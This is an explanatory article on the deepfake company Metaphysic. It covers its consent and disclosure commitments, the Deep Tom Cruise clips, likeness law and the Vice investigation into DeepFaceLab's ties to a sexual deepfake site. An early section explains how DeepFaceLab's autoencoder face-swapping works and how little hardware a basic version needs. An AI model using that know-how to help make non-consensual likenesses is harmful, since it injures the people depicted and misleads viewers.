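# Metaphysic's ethics commitments on consent, disclosure and refused uses of deepfakes

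## What Metaphysic was and what it promised

Metaphysic was a London company that made synthetic media, meaning images, video or audio that AI produces wholly or in part. Tom Graham, a lawyer turned technology entrepreneur, and Chris Umé, a Belgian visual effects artist, founded it in 2021. It specialised in deepfakes, which are synthetic media that show real people doing or saying things they did not do or say. It aimed to make what it called "hyperreal" video, which viewers cannot tell from camera footage. Its best-known film work was on Robert Zemeckis's *Here*, for which it made Tom Hanks and Robin Wright look decades younger. In February 2025 it merged into Brahma, an AI company owned by the visual effects group DNEG.

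Graham and Umé said from the beginning that they would do all this ethically. Metaphysic seems never to have published a formal code of ethics, so readers have to piece together its commitments from blog posts, press releases and interviews. These mix firm promises with hopes and open questions, often in the same paragraph.

### How a face swap is made

The company grew out of Deep Tom Cruise, a series of TikTok videos begun in early 2021 in which Umé put Tom Cruise's face on Miles Fisher, an actor who impersonates him. Umé described the process to Fortune that March (Kahn, 2021, *Deepfake master behind those viral Tom Cruise videos says the technology should be regulated*). He started with DeepFaceLab, a free, open-source face-swapping program, trained it on 13,000 images of Cruise from almost every angle, and then fine-tuned the result on another 5,000 to 6,000. The training took about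 two months. Each short clip then took two to three days to generate and another 24 hours to retouch frame by frame, fixing misaligned eyes or hair that changed from one moment to the next.

Kahn then told readers that deepfakes rely on a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one neural network produces fake images and a second tries to detect them. That is mostly wrong for DeepFaceLab. The better source is *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a paper by the program's own developers that lists Umé among its eleven authors. The paper divides the work into extraction, training and conversion.

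During extraction, the software finds the face in every frame of two videos, one of each person. It marks the positions of its features, turns and scales each face to a standard pose, and cuts a mask around it so that fingers or glasses do not spoil the training.

Training uses an autoencoder, in which an encoder reduces a picture of a face to a compact set of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the picture from them. The software adjusts both until the rebuilt face closely matches the original, scoring the error partly on overall structure and partly pixel by pixel. Users can weight errors around the eyes more heavily than errors on the cheeks. In the simpler of the program's two designs, the two people share one encoder but each has a separate decoder. Because the encoder processes both faces, its numbers come to represent what the faces have in common, such as expression and head angle, while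 each decoder supplies one person's looks. Passing a frame of Fisher through the shared encoder and then through Cruise's decoder produces Cruise's face with Fisher's expression. Training doesn't require matching pairs of pictures. The second design rearranges these parts so that the new face also picks up the lighting of the scene.

During conversion, the software puts the new face back into the frame by reversing the earlier rotation and scaling. It then matches the skin colour, blends the edges and sharpens the result.

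DeepFaceLab can swap faces without a GAN, though Umé may well have used one. Petrov and colleagues ran their models with and without a GAN and found that it brought out fine detail such as wrinkles and moles. People outside the project have used the program in the same way. *Practical Digital Disguises* (2022), a study that swapped faces to protect patients' privacy, lists settings for an autoencoder, an encoder and a decoder. Kahn's mistake is easy to make because the DeepFaceLab paper opens by crediting GANs as the inspiration for the whole field.

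Two features of the method bear on the ethics. The first is that it works from pictures of a person and does not need that person's cooperation; Kahn records no permission from Cruise. Umé did say that he could not have done the same to someone with far fewer public pictures, which gives private people some protection but does not help famous people. The second is that a basic version takes little time or equipment. For a comparison test, Petrov and colleagues trained a small version of their model, with faces 96 pixels across, for no more than three hours on a single gaming graphics card. Umé spent two months and got much better quality. Hany Farid, a specialist in video forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Fortune that he took the mouth in the clips for the actor's real one, but Umé had generated it. "Normal consumers cannot do what I did," Umé said. That was true in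 March 2021 but could not be expected to stay true.

### Three posts

Graham wrote the company's first statement, "Introducing Metaphysic", on 22 June 2021. "Introducing Metaphysic" gave the company's mission as expanding human expression "through the ethical application of AI" (Metaphysic, 2021). It also committed the company to safeguarding the rights of individuals, to a healthy internet and to examining the ethics of synthetic media as they evolved. These are all aims. Graham did not say which rights he meant or how he would safeguard them, so it is hard to say what would break the commitment. He came a little closer to a promise when he called it "imperative" to make content that teaches viewers how the technology works. Near the end he hoped that the community of creators could move "from ethical aspirations to more formal codes of conduct", and Metaphysic itself was still at the stage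 of aspirations that summer.

The same post contains a definition that matters more than the mission statement. Graham distinguished synthetic media in general from "malicious deepfakes", which he defined as those made to deceive or to harm the people they show. The definition does not mention consent. He mentioned consent only when he described other people's abuses, above all the pornographic videos of celebrities for which a Reddit user coined the word "deepfake" in 2017. A parody of Cruise made without asking him is therefore acceptable under this definition, as long as its maker does not intend to deceive anyone or harm him.

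Metaphysic published *Ethics and Synthetic Media* (2021) a day later. Its central passage is a list of five questions. Graham asked how to equip creators without also equipping people who mean harm, what to do about public figures and satire, and who counts as a public figure. He also asked whether the public would lose its trust in video or adapt, and how lawmakers could protect people without stifling an industry. He said these questions had no straightforward solutions and answered none of them directly, but he did take one position. He wrote that a deepfake made without the subject's consent could be devastating, but that a "blanket ban on non-consensual synthetic videos" would damage the role of humour and parody in speaking truth to power. In the rest of the post, he drew a comparison with the history of photography to calm fears about manipulated images.

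Graham deserves credit for putting the hard cases in writing, since a company seeking good publicity could easily have promised always to get consent and said nothing about exceptions. But the exception for satire came before there was any rule, and it covered the videos that had made the company well known.

The third post is undated, but it discusses the European Parliament's 23 April 2022 agreement on the Digital Services Act, so it dates from spring 2022 at the earliest. The tone had changed by then, and Metaphysic named the misuses that worried it: political misinformation (such as a recent fake video of Ukraine's President Zelensky), fraud with cloned faces and voices, and non-consensual sexual images, which it said fall disproportionately on women. The company also came closest in this post to making a promise that outsiders could test. It said its goal had always been to build its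 own versions of all the software it used, "in a way that no third party could access", and that nobody would be able to use that software "without moderation and restriction". Fifteen engineers were working on it.

Metaphysic said it would keep its own software closed because smartphone apps and open-source face-swapping tools put the technology in the hands of amateurs and so make harmful content more likely. DeepFaceLab, whose links to pornography became disputed, is one of these open-source tools, and Umé had helped write the paper that introduced it. Metaphysic admitted that it still used open-source programs alongside its own. It appears to have kept its own software closed, as promised. On a personal website, Beni Issembert, who helped found the company's research arm, describes its work as "closed-source for ethical reasons".

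The company also called for regulation, as Umé had done in his Fortune interview, and argued that Britain should treat sexual deepfakes much as it treats revenge pornography. It did not promise to obtain consent, refuse any kind of client or label its videos. Statements about consent appeared elsewhere. In April 2023 Graham spoke of "consent, consideration and compensation as core principles" (Cureton, *Metaphysic Launches Ethical AI Scientific Board*, 2023). That September, during the Hollywood strikes, Axios' *Startup gives stars new way to lock down their AI likenesses* (2023) quoted him as wanting a platform with "consent and compensation at its heart". He was launching Metaphysic PRO, which let performers store scans of their own faces and voices and, according to Metaphysic, manage consent around their use by third parties.

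### Who was meant to uphold the promises

The posts were backed by a group of people more than by a set of rules. In 2018 Umé joined a private server on Discord, a chat service, where a handful of leading deepfake makers traded techniques and, by Metaphysic's account, committed themselves to ethical uses. Graham called this coordination around "informal ethical standards". A small group of makers who know one another can enforce such standards quite well by shunning anyone who breaks them. It is much less clear how the standards would bind a company with investors, clients and staff who were never on the server.

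Metaphysic then started and sponsored an industry forum called Synthetic Futures. Reface's *Synthetic Futures Launches to Promote Positive Uses of Synthetic Media* lists Metaphysic, Synthesia, Respeecher and Wombo among the members, along with Umé and another well-known deepfake artist, Shamook. The forum was to work through online discussion, action groups and virtual events. The announcement lists no conditions of membership or penalties. Reface's involvement was odd given Metaphysic's worries about amateurs, since Reface's app let the public generate millions of synthetic videos a day.

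Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher who had earlier led research at a detection company, handled ethics inside Metaphysic. His Advertising Week biography lists him as Head of Policy and Partnerships and says he shaped the company's approach to developing the technology responsibly. Martin Anderson, a former employee, recalled in April 2026 that the company had an ethics department. In April 2023 Metaphysic added a scientific advisory board with Jeanne Fromer, a professor of intellectual property law at New York University; Renaud Lambiotte, a network scientist at Oxford; and Farid, the forensics expert whom the mouth in the Cruise deepfake had fooled. According to Cureton, the board was to advise on best practice, law and ethics as well as on products. Metaphysic also approached Andrew McStay, who studies AI that reads emotions, that year. Bangor University's *Advising/collaboration with metaphysic.ai*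 records that the company asked him to review its systems for ethical harm.

The list is respectable for a young effects company, and hiring a forensics expert and a critic of emotional AI suggests that the company wanted more than praise. But everyone on the list was an adviser. The company did not say in its posts or announcements that any of them could stop a project, and it had no written code for them to apply.

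Another member of Synthetic Futures, D-ID, whose software animates still photographs of faces, did publish a pledge. It appeared on 29 October 2021, four months after Metaphysic's first posts, and has ten headings. D-ID (2021) undertook not to license its platform knowingly to political parties, and not to work knowingly with pornography publishers, terrorist organisations or arms manufacturers. It would write ethical-use clauses into its contracts so that it could cut off customers who broke them, and carry out random audits where the law and the technology allowed. Until the industry had a shared system for tracing synthetic media, it would work to see that all uses of its technology were "clearly marked or understood as synthetic". Many of these sentences are hedged with "strive" and "endeavour", and a company that audits itself can be lenient. But a journalist who found a political party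 using D-ID's platform could have quoted the pledge back to the company. The pledge, including the commitment to audits, was still on D-ID's website in June 2024 (D-ID, 2024).

D-ID also described how it wrote its pledge in *How We Got To Our Ethics Pledge*, an article that Synthetic Futures published first and that is franker than most corporate writing on the subject. D-ID said that start-ups are under great pressure to grow fast, so it feels unnatural to restrict themselves. Consent was also difficult because D-ID's technology had powered a popular service that animated photographs of dead relatives, who could not agree to anything. The company decided that the good of reconnecting families outweighed that. It warned others against guidelines too weak to be worth having and, perhaps worse, against "making a promise you can't live up to". The second warning is probably the best defence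 of Metaphysic's vagueness, since a young company that does not yet know what its clients will ask for may prefer a modest aim to a rule it will have to break. D-ID faced the same uncertainty, but found that drafting the rules forced it to set up procedures it would not otherwise have considered.

### The merger into Brahma

On 18 February 2025 DNEG announced that Brahma had acquired Metaphysic. The deal, a merger, left Brahma valued at 1.43 billion dollars, according to Digital Media World. In DNEG's *Brahma Announces the Acquisition of Metaphysic* (2025), Graham spoke of businesses "owning their data" and of a system that "starts with securing your IP and ends with new revenue streams". The text does not contain the words "consent", "disclosure" or "ethics". That omission doesn't show much, because merger announcements are written for investors and customers. Still, owning data is different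 from having consent to use it, since a studio can own every frame of an actor's performance without the actor having agreed to a synthetic version of it.

The merger also made it harder to keep the one testable promise from 2022, that Metaphysic would guard against misuse by keeping its tools in its own hands or restricting access to them. Prabhu Narasimhan, Brahma's executive chairman, said he would take the company from a niche in high-end film and television to "enterprise and content creators across every industry". Selling to vetted customers would not necessarily break the promise, but protection would then depend on how carefully the company vets them. That makes a written policy more important than it was when a few artists did all the work.

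DNEG had said that Graham would become chief executive of Brahma once the two firms combined. But when BRAHMA AI (2025) announced in November that the integration was complete, Narasimhan was chief executive. The announcement was about governance, compliance and efficiency. Metaphysic's name now appears mainly in honours for its earlier work. In September 2026 the Television Academy (2026) listed "Metaphysic (Brahma AI)" among four recipients of an engineering Emmy for AI-based face replacement. BRAHMA AI (2026) said that Atman, its line of digital humans, is now based on the same research.

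Brahma returned to the subject of consent when selling Atman. Broadcast's *Pair will work together to further work on high fidelity digital humans*, a 2026 article on a partnership with Google Cloud, reports that people whose digital doubles Brahma makes own and control their data, including how and where their likeness (their recognisable face, voice and manner) appears. Consent controls apply at every stage. Brahma also embeds a watermark in every file when it is created, using C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a piece of media came from and who has edited it since. Issembert, Brahma's vice president for trust and data governance, came from Metaphysic and sits on C2PA working groups, so there is some continuity in the people behind the policy.

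These commitments are more specific than any in Metaphysic's three posts, but they come from product publicity. Brahma appears to have issued no separate policy setting out who may refuse what, or which work the company itself will turn down. D-ID had already pointed out in its article for Synthetic Futures that a watermark of this kind is "close to useless" unless the main platforms read it.

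## Consent: the rule and its exceptions

In August 2021, two months after its launch, Metaphysic said that it required the subject's consent for commercial projects, according to Metz's *How a deepfake Tom Cruise on TikTok turned into a very real AI company*. After the company had raised $7.5 million from its first investors, Graham told Quartz, "We will only work with consent for commercial kind of stuff." When asked, he confirmed that he meant the consent of the people being imitated.

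The person whose face appears on screen has to consent, and the performer underneath the synthetic face cannot consent on that person's behalf. Graham did not define "commercial" or say whether consent had to be in writing, whether it covered one project or many, or whether a person could withdraw it. The closest he came to addressing these questions was a comparison with film acting. He said famous actors who don't want to be in a film don't turn up, but the trouble with synthetic media is that somebody who has their data can make the film anyway.

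When Quartz asked whether he had Cruise's consent for Deep Tom Cruise, he again cited the exception for parody and satire from his 2021 post. He did not think the Cruise clips were political parody, but he thought it important that people could "create things like that". This confuses whether a video is satire with whether it makes money. An advertisement can be a parody, and a video that earns nothing can have no satirical point. If the exception depends on money, Metaphysic could never sell a parody of an unwilling politician. A test based on satire would allow that sale, but would require permission for unpaid clips such as the one Metaphysic made of a film star biting into a lollipop.

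### From podcast promotion to showreel

The clips grew out of a video Fisher made in August 2019, in which he played Cruise announcing a mock run for president. Umé put Cruise's face on Fisher's and posted the result on YouTube beside the original. He told Kahn that he had tried to reach Fisher through social media for permission and never heard back, though it isn't clear whether he tried before or after posting. The request was for the use of Fisher's performance and didn't cover the use of Cruise's face.

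A year later Fisher asked for help with a sequel, which came out in January 2021 with credits for both men. He also wanted extra clips to promote his podcast. They filmed four, and three became the viral TikTok videos of late February. Graham's description of the series as an art project to raise awareness of deepfakes slightly overstates its purpose, because promoting a podcast is at least mildly commercial, even if it wasn't the only motive.

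On 5 March 2021 Umé said that the account had served its purpose and "the project is done", according to The Verge's *Tom Cruise deepfake creator says public shouldn’t be worried about ‘one-click fakes’*. But the project continued. By June, when Metaphysic launched, there were ten Cruise videos, and the company was presenting them to brands and production houses as proof that its footage could pass for live shots, according to Douglas (2021), *Deepfake Tom Cruise creator launches production house creating hyperreal content*. By August the sound credit on at least one clip read "Metaphysic.ai", as reproduced in My Kiss Radio's *Tom Cruise Deepfake Creators Start A New AI Company* (2021), and the account had started to feature other celebrities, including Mariah Carey. TechRadar later described the account as "Metaphysic-owned", with five million followers.

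On a plain reading, Metaphysic's own rule required Cruise's consent once the clips became advertising, which they did when the company kept running the account and adding to it while selling what the clips demonstrated. Fisher talked about that consent as something still to come. If they had it, he said, they could "move beyond just small parody clips" and everybody would get paid. In the company's defence, Fisher and Umé had not earned money from the account itself, according to TODAY, and there is no sign that Metaphysic sold Cruise's face to a client. The first few clips are also easier to defend, because artists show old work to win new clients, and an unpaid parody doesn't become an advertisement when its maker later opens a studio.

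### Cruise's silence

Umé and Graham gave three accounts of what happened when they asked for Cruise's consent. In August 2021 Umé told Metz that he had written to Cruise's management, offering to take down the videos and hand over the account if Cruise disapproved. The reply only confirmed that the message had arrived. Graham later told Quartz that the company had contacted Cruise's team many times, had offered ownership and a say in the videos, and had eventually heard that the team had no specific comment. By February 2023 Graham was giving a more favorable account, saying in CoinDesk's *AI Company Co-Founder Addresses Ethics of Tom Cruise 'Deepfake' Videos* (2023) that Cruise's team "ultimately" had no issue with the videos.

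"No objection" is a stronger claim than "no comment", and the account became more favourable to the company without any public statement from Cruise to support it. Cruise's representatives did not answer CNN in 2021, and Cruise did not answer NBC. There may have been another conversation in between, or Graham may have been shortening a long story for a television interview.

Silence from a film star's office is weak evidence of anything. *Mission Impossible?* (Walker 2021), a post for Harvard's sports and entertainment law journal, considers the real Cruise's legal options. He could sue for defamation, but would have to prove actual malice and damage to his reputation, and would probably struggle to show that fake magic tricks had lost him roles. A claim against TikTok would have to overcome section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from most lawsuits over what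 their users post. A lawyer might well advise a client in that position to say nothing, since objecting would make news and approving would give away something he might want to sell later.

Graham's comparison with film acting doesn't support his argument here either, because an actor who doesn't turn up has declined the role, and Cruise did not participate.

Umé deserves some credit for offering a veto. He told Metz that if any of the celebrities ever felt bad about a video, he would be the first to take it down. But a veto requires the subject to notice the video, find its maker and complain, possibly after millions of people have watched it. Cruise has staff who can do this. Graham asked CoinDesk, "But what about regular people?", and that question applies to his own company too.

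### Would he object, and was it his decision?

Philosophers differ on whether the absence of an objection is enough. De Ruiter (2021) argues in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* that it can be. She judges a deepfake by whether the person shown would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. She treats consent as the best evidence that the person would not object, but also accepts the absence of "known, foreseeable, or probable disapproval".

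De Ruiter's argument begins with Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means to our own ends. She adds the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that people *are* bodies and don't merely have them. Other people know us by our face and voice, so a realistic fake made against our will interferes with who we are to them. De Ruiter calls the protection against this a right to digital self-representation, though it does not entitle anyone to control everything that others make of them.

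Deep Tom Cruise does fairly well on this test, leaving aside whether it fooled people. The clips are affectionate and their makers seem to have meant no harm. The test's weak point is the word "probable", because somebody had to guess whether Cruise would mind, and Umé and Fisher, who made that guess, wanted to post the videos. Umé's standard was narrower than de Ruiter's because it concerned harm to Cruise's image, and a person can object to a portrayal that doesn't harm his image. Umé told *60 Minutes*, in a remark reproduced by Maravegias (2021), that as long as they made clear it was parody, they were doing nothing to harm Cruise's image.

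The clips are much harder to justify under the theory in Kirkpatrick's *Deepfakes at face value* (2026), which starts with wrongs that hurt nobody. A trespasser who damages nothing still wrongs the owner, because the owner had the right to decide who came in. Similarly, if you owe someone fifty pounds and he steals your chequebook and forges a cheque for that sum, he receives only what you owed him, but he has still made a decision that was yours to make.

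Kirkpatrick argues that people have authority over the use of their face and voice to generate new performances. On this view, a performance made without consent is not permissible just because the source pictures were public, nobody suffers, or the maker admits it is fake.

A right like that could easily forbid portraits and cartoons too, so Kirkpatrick separates depiction from simulation. A painter uses skill to interpret the subject, and the result is a work about that person. A deepfake maker feeds the person's biometric data (the measurable features of a face or voice) into a program and gets what looks like the person's own act. On this view, Fisher's impression of Cruise was acceptable in 2019 but stopped being acceptable when Umé laid a trained model of Cruise's face over it. Parody does not excuse a deepfake, and Kirkpatrick's example of acceptable satire is a crude drawing of a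 politician.

That line is hard to apply to these clips. Umé told Kahn that in some moments, notably in the golf video, viewers see only Fisher's real face and can't easily tell. Kirkpatrick would have to say that a short comedy clip wrongs Cruise in some frames and not in others. The voice and mannerisms are Fisher's interpretation throughout, which is exactly what Kirkpatrick allows. His main cases are also sexual, and he concedes that he has reached a stalemate with readers who see nothing wrong with a sexual deepfake kept entirely private. Intuitions that a deepfaked coin trick wrongs Cruise are presumably weaker still. But Kirkpatrick is more convincing than de Ruiter on silence, because if the decision belongs to Cruise, nobody else can make it by waiting to see whether he complains.

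Graham later took a position much like Kirkpatrick's. In GamesBeat's *Metaphysic CEO files for copyright of his own AI likeness*, he said that third parties could insert regular people's avatars into content without their consent. "This is not right," he said, and people should never lose control of their identity or biometric data. He was talking about regular people, but he gave no reason why famous people should lose that control. The need to speak truth to power hardly justifies an exception for clips that he had said were not political parody.

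### Every Anyone and Metaphysic Pro

Graham's answer for regular people was Every Anyone, a side project that let a person upload a selfie and get back a realistic avatar, as Kahn (2022) described in *Deepfakes are stealing the show on ‘America’s Got Talent’*. The avatar came with a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique entry on a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. In *Living as NFTs in the Metaverse*, Graham (2022) set out a wider plan to keep sensitive face and voice data offline and link to it through a token in the owner's digital wallet. Owners would log in to virtual meetings or games with the wallet, decide who could use their data and how, and perhaps take a share of the revenue.

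This could work among companies that agreed to respect it. People could also, in theory, check that they were dealing with someone's authorised avatar and not an impostor's. But the system could not stop anyone who ignored it and worked from public footage, as Umé had with Cruise. Graham acknowledged that he did not know how people who lost their keys would recover their identities, and he worried about detailed biometric data reaching every developer who builds a virtual world. Changing the permission on a ledger does not delete a copy that a developer already has.

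Metaphysic Pro, the company's 2023 storage service for performers, was more conventional. VentureBeat reported that the subscription included a professional studio scan, and that customers could also store motion capture and favourite catchphrases. Metaphysic promised to encrypt the data and delete all of it on request. Tom Hanks, Anne Hathaway and Paris Hilton were among its customers.

The service gave performers control over a very good master scan. This was useful because a studio that wants high quality will often prefer that scan to whatever it can collect online, and will have to ask for it. The service could not control footage that was already public or scans that studios had made themselves. Background actors were especially worried about studio scans, and VentureBeat pointed out that the price of $8,000 to $10,000 a year was probably beyond most of these actors.

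Graham hoped that copyright would provide some of the protection that storage could not. The US Copyright Office had refused to register AI-generated work that humans had not primarily created, but he argued that an AI likeness could still qualify if its subject put enough effort into making it. He told VentureBeat that the likeness is "like a character" that looks exactly like its subject. He tried the idea on himself first. He recorded a three-minute video on his phone, worked with his staff on the avatar's look, and then applied to register it.

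Metaphysic conceded in the statement GamesBeat printed that it was unclear how much registration would help against imitators. The doubt is reasonable, because copyright prevents people from copying a particular work, and an impostor who trains a new model on other footage of Graham has arguably not copied his avatar.

Even perfect control over the data wouldn't stop performers from being pressured to consent. A consent tool records that someone agreed but can't show whether they were free to refuse. Actors feared that studios would push young performers into selling the rights to their biometric data forever, and Graham admitted to Kahn that the industry had to deal with this and that regulation had a role.

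### Consent for the dead

Graham's rule, taken literally, would forbid recreating dead people for commercial work unless they had agreed while alive. Umé was already recreating dead people before the company existed. In 2019 he made Jacques Brel, the Belgian singer who died in 1978, appear to perform a new version of one of his songs, as Fortune (2021) reported. One of Metaphysic's early commercial jobs was a campaign for the Belgian Football Association that recreated two dead managers of the national team. For work like this, Graham can only have meant that somebody else must consent, and he did not tell Quartz who.

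De Ruiter would ask the next of kin, because they are in the best position to judge what the dead person would have wanted. She grants that relatives sometimes disagree, particularly over large sums of money. Some people settle the matter in advance, as the actor Robin Williams did by barring commercial use of his voice and image for 25 years after his death.

Kirkpatrick also accepts the revival of dead actors if film-makers have "the relevant permissions", but it is hard to see who could give them under his theory. He thinks a deepfake is wrong because it makes people appear to perform acts that are not their own, and a widow's permission would not make the act her dead husband's.

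In 2022 Metaphysic recreated Elvis Presley on the television show *America's Got Talent*. It is unclear who gave permission. Authentic Brands Group, a licensing company, had owned most of the commercial rights in Presley's name and image since 2013, so a producer could legally stage such an act with the company's permission, without asking the people de Ruiter has in mind.

Permission to use Ian Holm's likeness is easier to trace. Holm played an android in *Alien* (1979) and died in 2020. The makers of *Alien: Romulus* (2024) gave his face to another android, Rook, and animated it with Metaphysic's tools, according to Cartoon Brew's *DNEG Acquires Metaphysic, Firm Responsible For AI De-Aging In ‘Here’*. The director, Fede Álvarez, said when the film came out that Holm's widow and children had agreed. Their agreement meets de Ruiter's standard about as well as anyone can, but it is still a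 guess about what Holm would have wanted.

### Likeness law and actors' contracts

In the United States, most protection for a person's likeness comes from state right of publicity laws, which give people varying degrees of control over commercial uses of their name and image. Kirkpatrick points out that this control can let a celebrity refuse to appear in advertising at all, as well as demand payment. The laws usually don't cover non-commercial uses, and Graham made roughly the same distinction. States also differ in how they protect people after death. Walker noted in 2021 that New York had extended its protection to 40 years after death.

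California tightened its rules in January 2025, generally requiring film-makers to get permission from whoever holds a dead performer's rights before using a digital replica of the performer, with exceptions that include parody and satire. The NO FAKES Act, a bill its sponsors reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, was drafted to give everyone a national right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, with similar exceptions.

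Actors' contracts cover details that Graham left out. Under the agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike, a studio generally had to get a performer's consent for a digital replica and give a reasonably specific description of the intended use, so a single general consent was not enough.

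## Refusing sexual and political deepfakes

Metaphysic repeatedly condemned sexual deepfakes, which put people into sexual imagery without their consent. Its 2022 post counted them among the "grave misuses" of the technology and called for urgent safeguards. That year Vice's technology section, Motherboard, published an investigation titled *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From ‘Deep Tom Cruise’*. Graham told its reporters that the company existed "to offer alternatives and to move away from this dodgy stuff", and Metaphysic told them that Umé had never made pornography.

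The company doesn't seem to have made this a written rule, as D-ID did when it pledged not to knowingly work with pornography publishers. For commercial work it hardly needed one, because Graham's promise to get the subject's consent already ruled out sexual deepfakes. It is less clear what Metaphysic would have told a performer who wanted to license her own face for pornography.

The reasons for refusing sexual and political deepfakes differ. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, argues that the main wrong of a sexual deepfake lies in making and spreading it without consent, whether or not it fools anyone. In 2018 somebody circulated a fabricated pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. Few people believed it was real, but it still brought her widespread abuse and rape threats, so a label saying "fake" would not have helped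 her. Whether viewers believe the video matters much more when it shows a politician, so a company that wants to refuse political deepfakes has to decide which ones to refuse.

### Satire with a politician's face

Umé told Kahn in March 2021 that he wouldn't work with a government that wanted deepfakes for disinformation or propaganda. He had also told Vice that people should not be free to use the technology for "changing political speeches without consequences". Metaphysic later listed political misinformation among the misuses it was worried about.

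These statements don't amount to a ban on political work. Umé was speaking for himself, three months before the company's launch, and he ruled out only governments with one kind of purpose. That doesn't cover a party, a campaign committee or a rich donor. In its post, the company condemned misinformation but didn't say which commissions it would turn down, whereas D-ID's pledge named political parties.

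A wider ban would also have been awkward, because Umé had already worked on political comedy. He belonged to Deep Voodoo, the studio that the *South Park* creators Trey Parker and Matt Stone assembled with the comedian Peter Serafinowicz to make *Sassy Justice*, a satirical web series. The first episode came out on 26 October 2020, eight days before the US presidential election. The hero is Fred Sassy, a local television reporter in Cheyenne, Wyoming, whom Serafinowicz plays with Donald Trump's face. Deepfakes of Trump, Ivanka Trump and Al Gore also appear as themselves, and one of Mark Zuckerberg appears as the "Dialysis King of Cheyenne". Much of the comedy is about media manipulation. Kahn doesn't say which faces Umé made.

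The mock Cruise campaign was milder, since Cruise wasn't running for office. In the January 2021 sequel, Fisher, playing Cruise, concedes defeat, and the deepfake replaces his face only in the last moments. A viewer who thought it was real would have been misled about an actor's ambitions, but not about an actual candidate.

Satire of this kind works only if the audience knows that it is watching a fake. *Sassy Justice* as a whole makes this obvious, because it shows Trump reporting the news in Wyoming. But somebody used the same method in 2022 to make President Zelensky appear to surrender, and a ten-second clip from a scene in which Trump plays himself could leave out most of the clues that it is fake.

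Umé's refusal also draws the line in a different place. Propaganda can be funny, one-sided and obviously fake all at once. If a government commissioned a *Sassy Justice* about its opponents, he would presumably refuse, even though the video would deceive nobody. His refusal would not cover the same video commissioned by a candidate's campaign, but Graham's promise to get the subject's consent for commercial work would rule it out, unless the company applied its exception for satire.

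The theories of consent don't help much here. Politicians usually object to satire about them, so any test that gives weight to the subject's objection risks letting them veto it. De Ruiter's test at least considers deception and intention too. Kirkpatrick's theory would rule out *Sassy Justice* entirely, which seems too strict.

Umé and Graham would still have had to judge case by case whether a fake was deceptive, with advisers who had no declared power to overrule them. They never published a test for this. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports one suggested by a deepfake maker in an interview, who said a fake is unacceptable if it would fool your grandmother into believing something bad about somebody. This test is better than it sounds, because it assumes a viewer who is easy to fool and doesn't excuse a fake for its maker's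 good intentions.

### The Motherboard investigation

DeepFaceLab, the open-source program used to make the Cruise videos, was the hardest test of Metaphysic's refusal of sexual deepfakes. Umé linked to the program's project page below a YouTube video explaining how he had made them. That page directed readers to Mr. Deepfakes, then the largest website for sexual deepfakes, for the main guide to the software, collections of face images and technical discussion. The investigation's title refers to these two clicks.

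The software and the site also depended on each other in other ways. Makers taught one another on the site's forum and showed and sold their results in its video section, and some members helped develop the software. DeepFaceLab's main developer, who goes by the name Ivan Perov, posted there. According to Vice, he had shared a set of face images of a celebrity who was a minor at the time, although the site had a blacklist meant to prevent this.

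Vice's reporters argued from this that nobody could support DeepFaceLab without actively supporting non-consensual pornography. They wrote that makers of popular videos who credit the program send viewers towards the site and so normalize the harm. They also cited a 2019 study co-written by Ajder, Metaphysic's head of policy, which found that 96 per cent of deepfake videos were pornographic. DeepFaceLab's page claimed that the program had produced more than 95 per cent of all deepfake videos, but the reporters could not verify this figure.

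Umé also belonged to the program's Discord server, where he was one of a handful of people, among hundreds, with the title "deepfaker". The first message in its main discussion channel, from January 2021, is a joke from Perov to Umé about a video of Trump. The server did not host explicit material, but members asked for help making it and got answers. Umé appears to have left the server after the reporters interviewed Graham. Another Metaphysic employee was still a member when they wrote the article.

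Umé's name also appeared on the DeepFaceLab paper, and the online list of authors included "Mr. Dpfks", the name the pornography site's operator used. This was probably less serious than it looks, because Kunlin Liu, who submitted the paper, told Vice that both men had contributed to the software project and not to the paper. He said he had removed their names from the current version but had forgotten to change the online list. Vice found that Umé's name was still in both places.

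The reporters found no evidence that Umé had ever made a sexual deepfake, and they never saw him discuss pornography with anyone in the DeepFaceLab community. In the messages they describe, he jokes, thanks people for praise and talks about his Cruise videos. Their case against him therefore rests on his association with that community and on the credit and attention he gave DeepFaceLab.

### Three replies from one company

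Graham's main defence was that Umé had credited the people whose software he used, which "seems like the right thing to do", and that this did not mean he endorsed them. A spokesperson added after publication that all major creators and companies give such credit, and that Metaphysic did not endorse any site that used the software for harm.

Graham was less convincing on the facts. He said that the company had "substantively" moved away from DeepFaceLab, but a video Umé had shared that January and the company's showcase of its advertisement for the Belgian Football Association both credited the program. He also said, "We actively don't have anything to do with these people," which is hard to reconcile with a company employee's presence on their server.

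Graham thought Umé had done "some product testing", but the spokesperson later said that Umé had never tested the program and had only given permission, in April 2020, for the paper to use images from his earlier work. Umé learned from the reporters that the paper listed him beside the site's operator, and then asked for his name to be removed. The spokesperson's account fits Liu's statement that Umé did not work on the paper, but not his statement that Umé had contributed to the software.

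Graham may not have known much about DeepFaceLab. He wondered aloud whether Perov was one person, a team or the Russian government, though Vice had no reason to suspect the government was involved. But a company that promoted itself as ethical should have found out who made the program behind its best-known work.

Ajder, the company's head of policy, took a much harsher view than Graham, its chief executive, and was closer to the reporters on the central question. He had worked with victims of sexual deepfakes, and he called the developer's links to the pornography sites "abhorrent". He granted that Graham was right "on one level", but said people should be trying to starve the developer "of any oxygen". That advice is difficult to reconcile with a link under a popular video.

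### What a refusal asks of the people who make it

Graham also argued that open-source software cannot be recalled, saying "once the cat's out of the bag, it's out of the bag". Nikolay Chervoniy, another DeepFaceLab developer, told Vice that his team was developing a tool and was not responsible for how people used it. Widder and colleagues interviewed eleven men who developed, moderated or used a rival open-source face-swapping project, and heard versions of both arguments from interviewees who disapproved of sexual deepfakes. One said that nobody blames the paint manufacturer for an offensive painting, and another said that the genie was out of the bottle.

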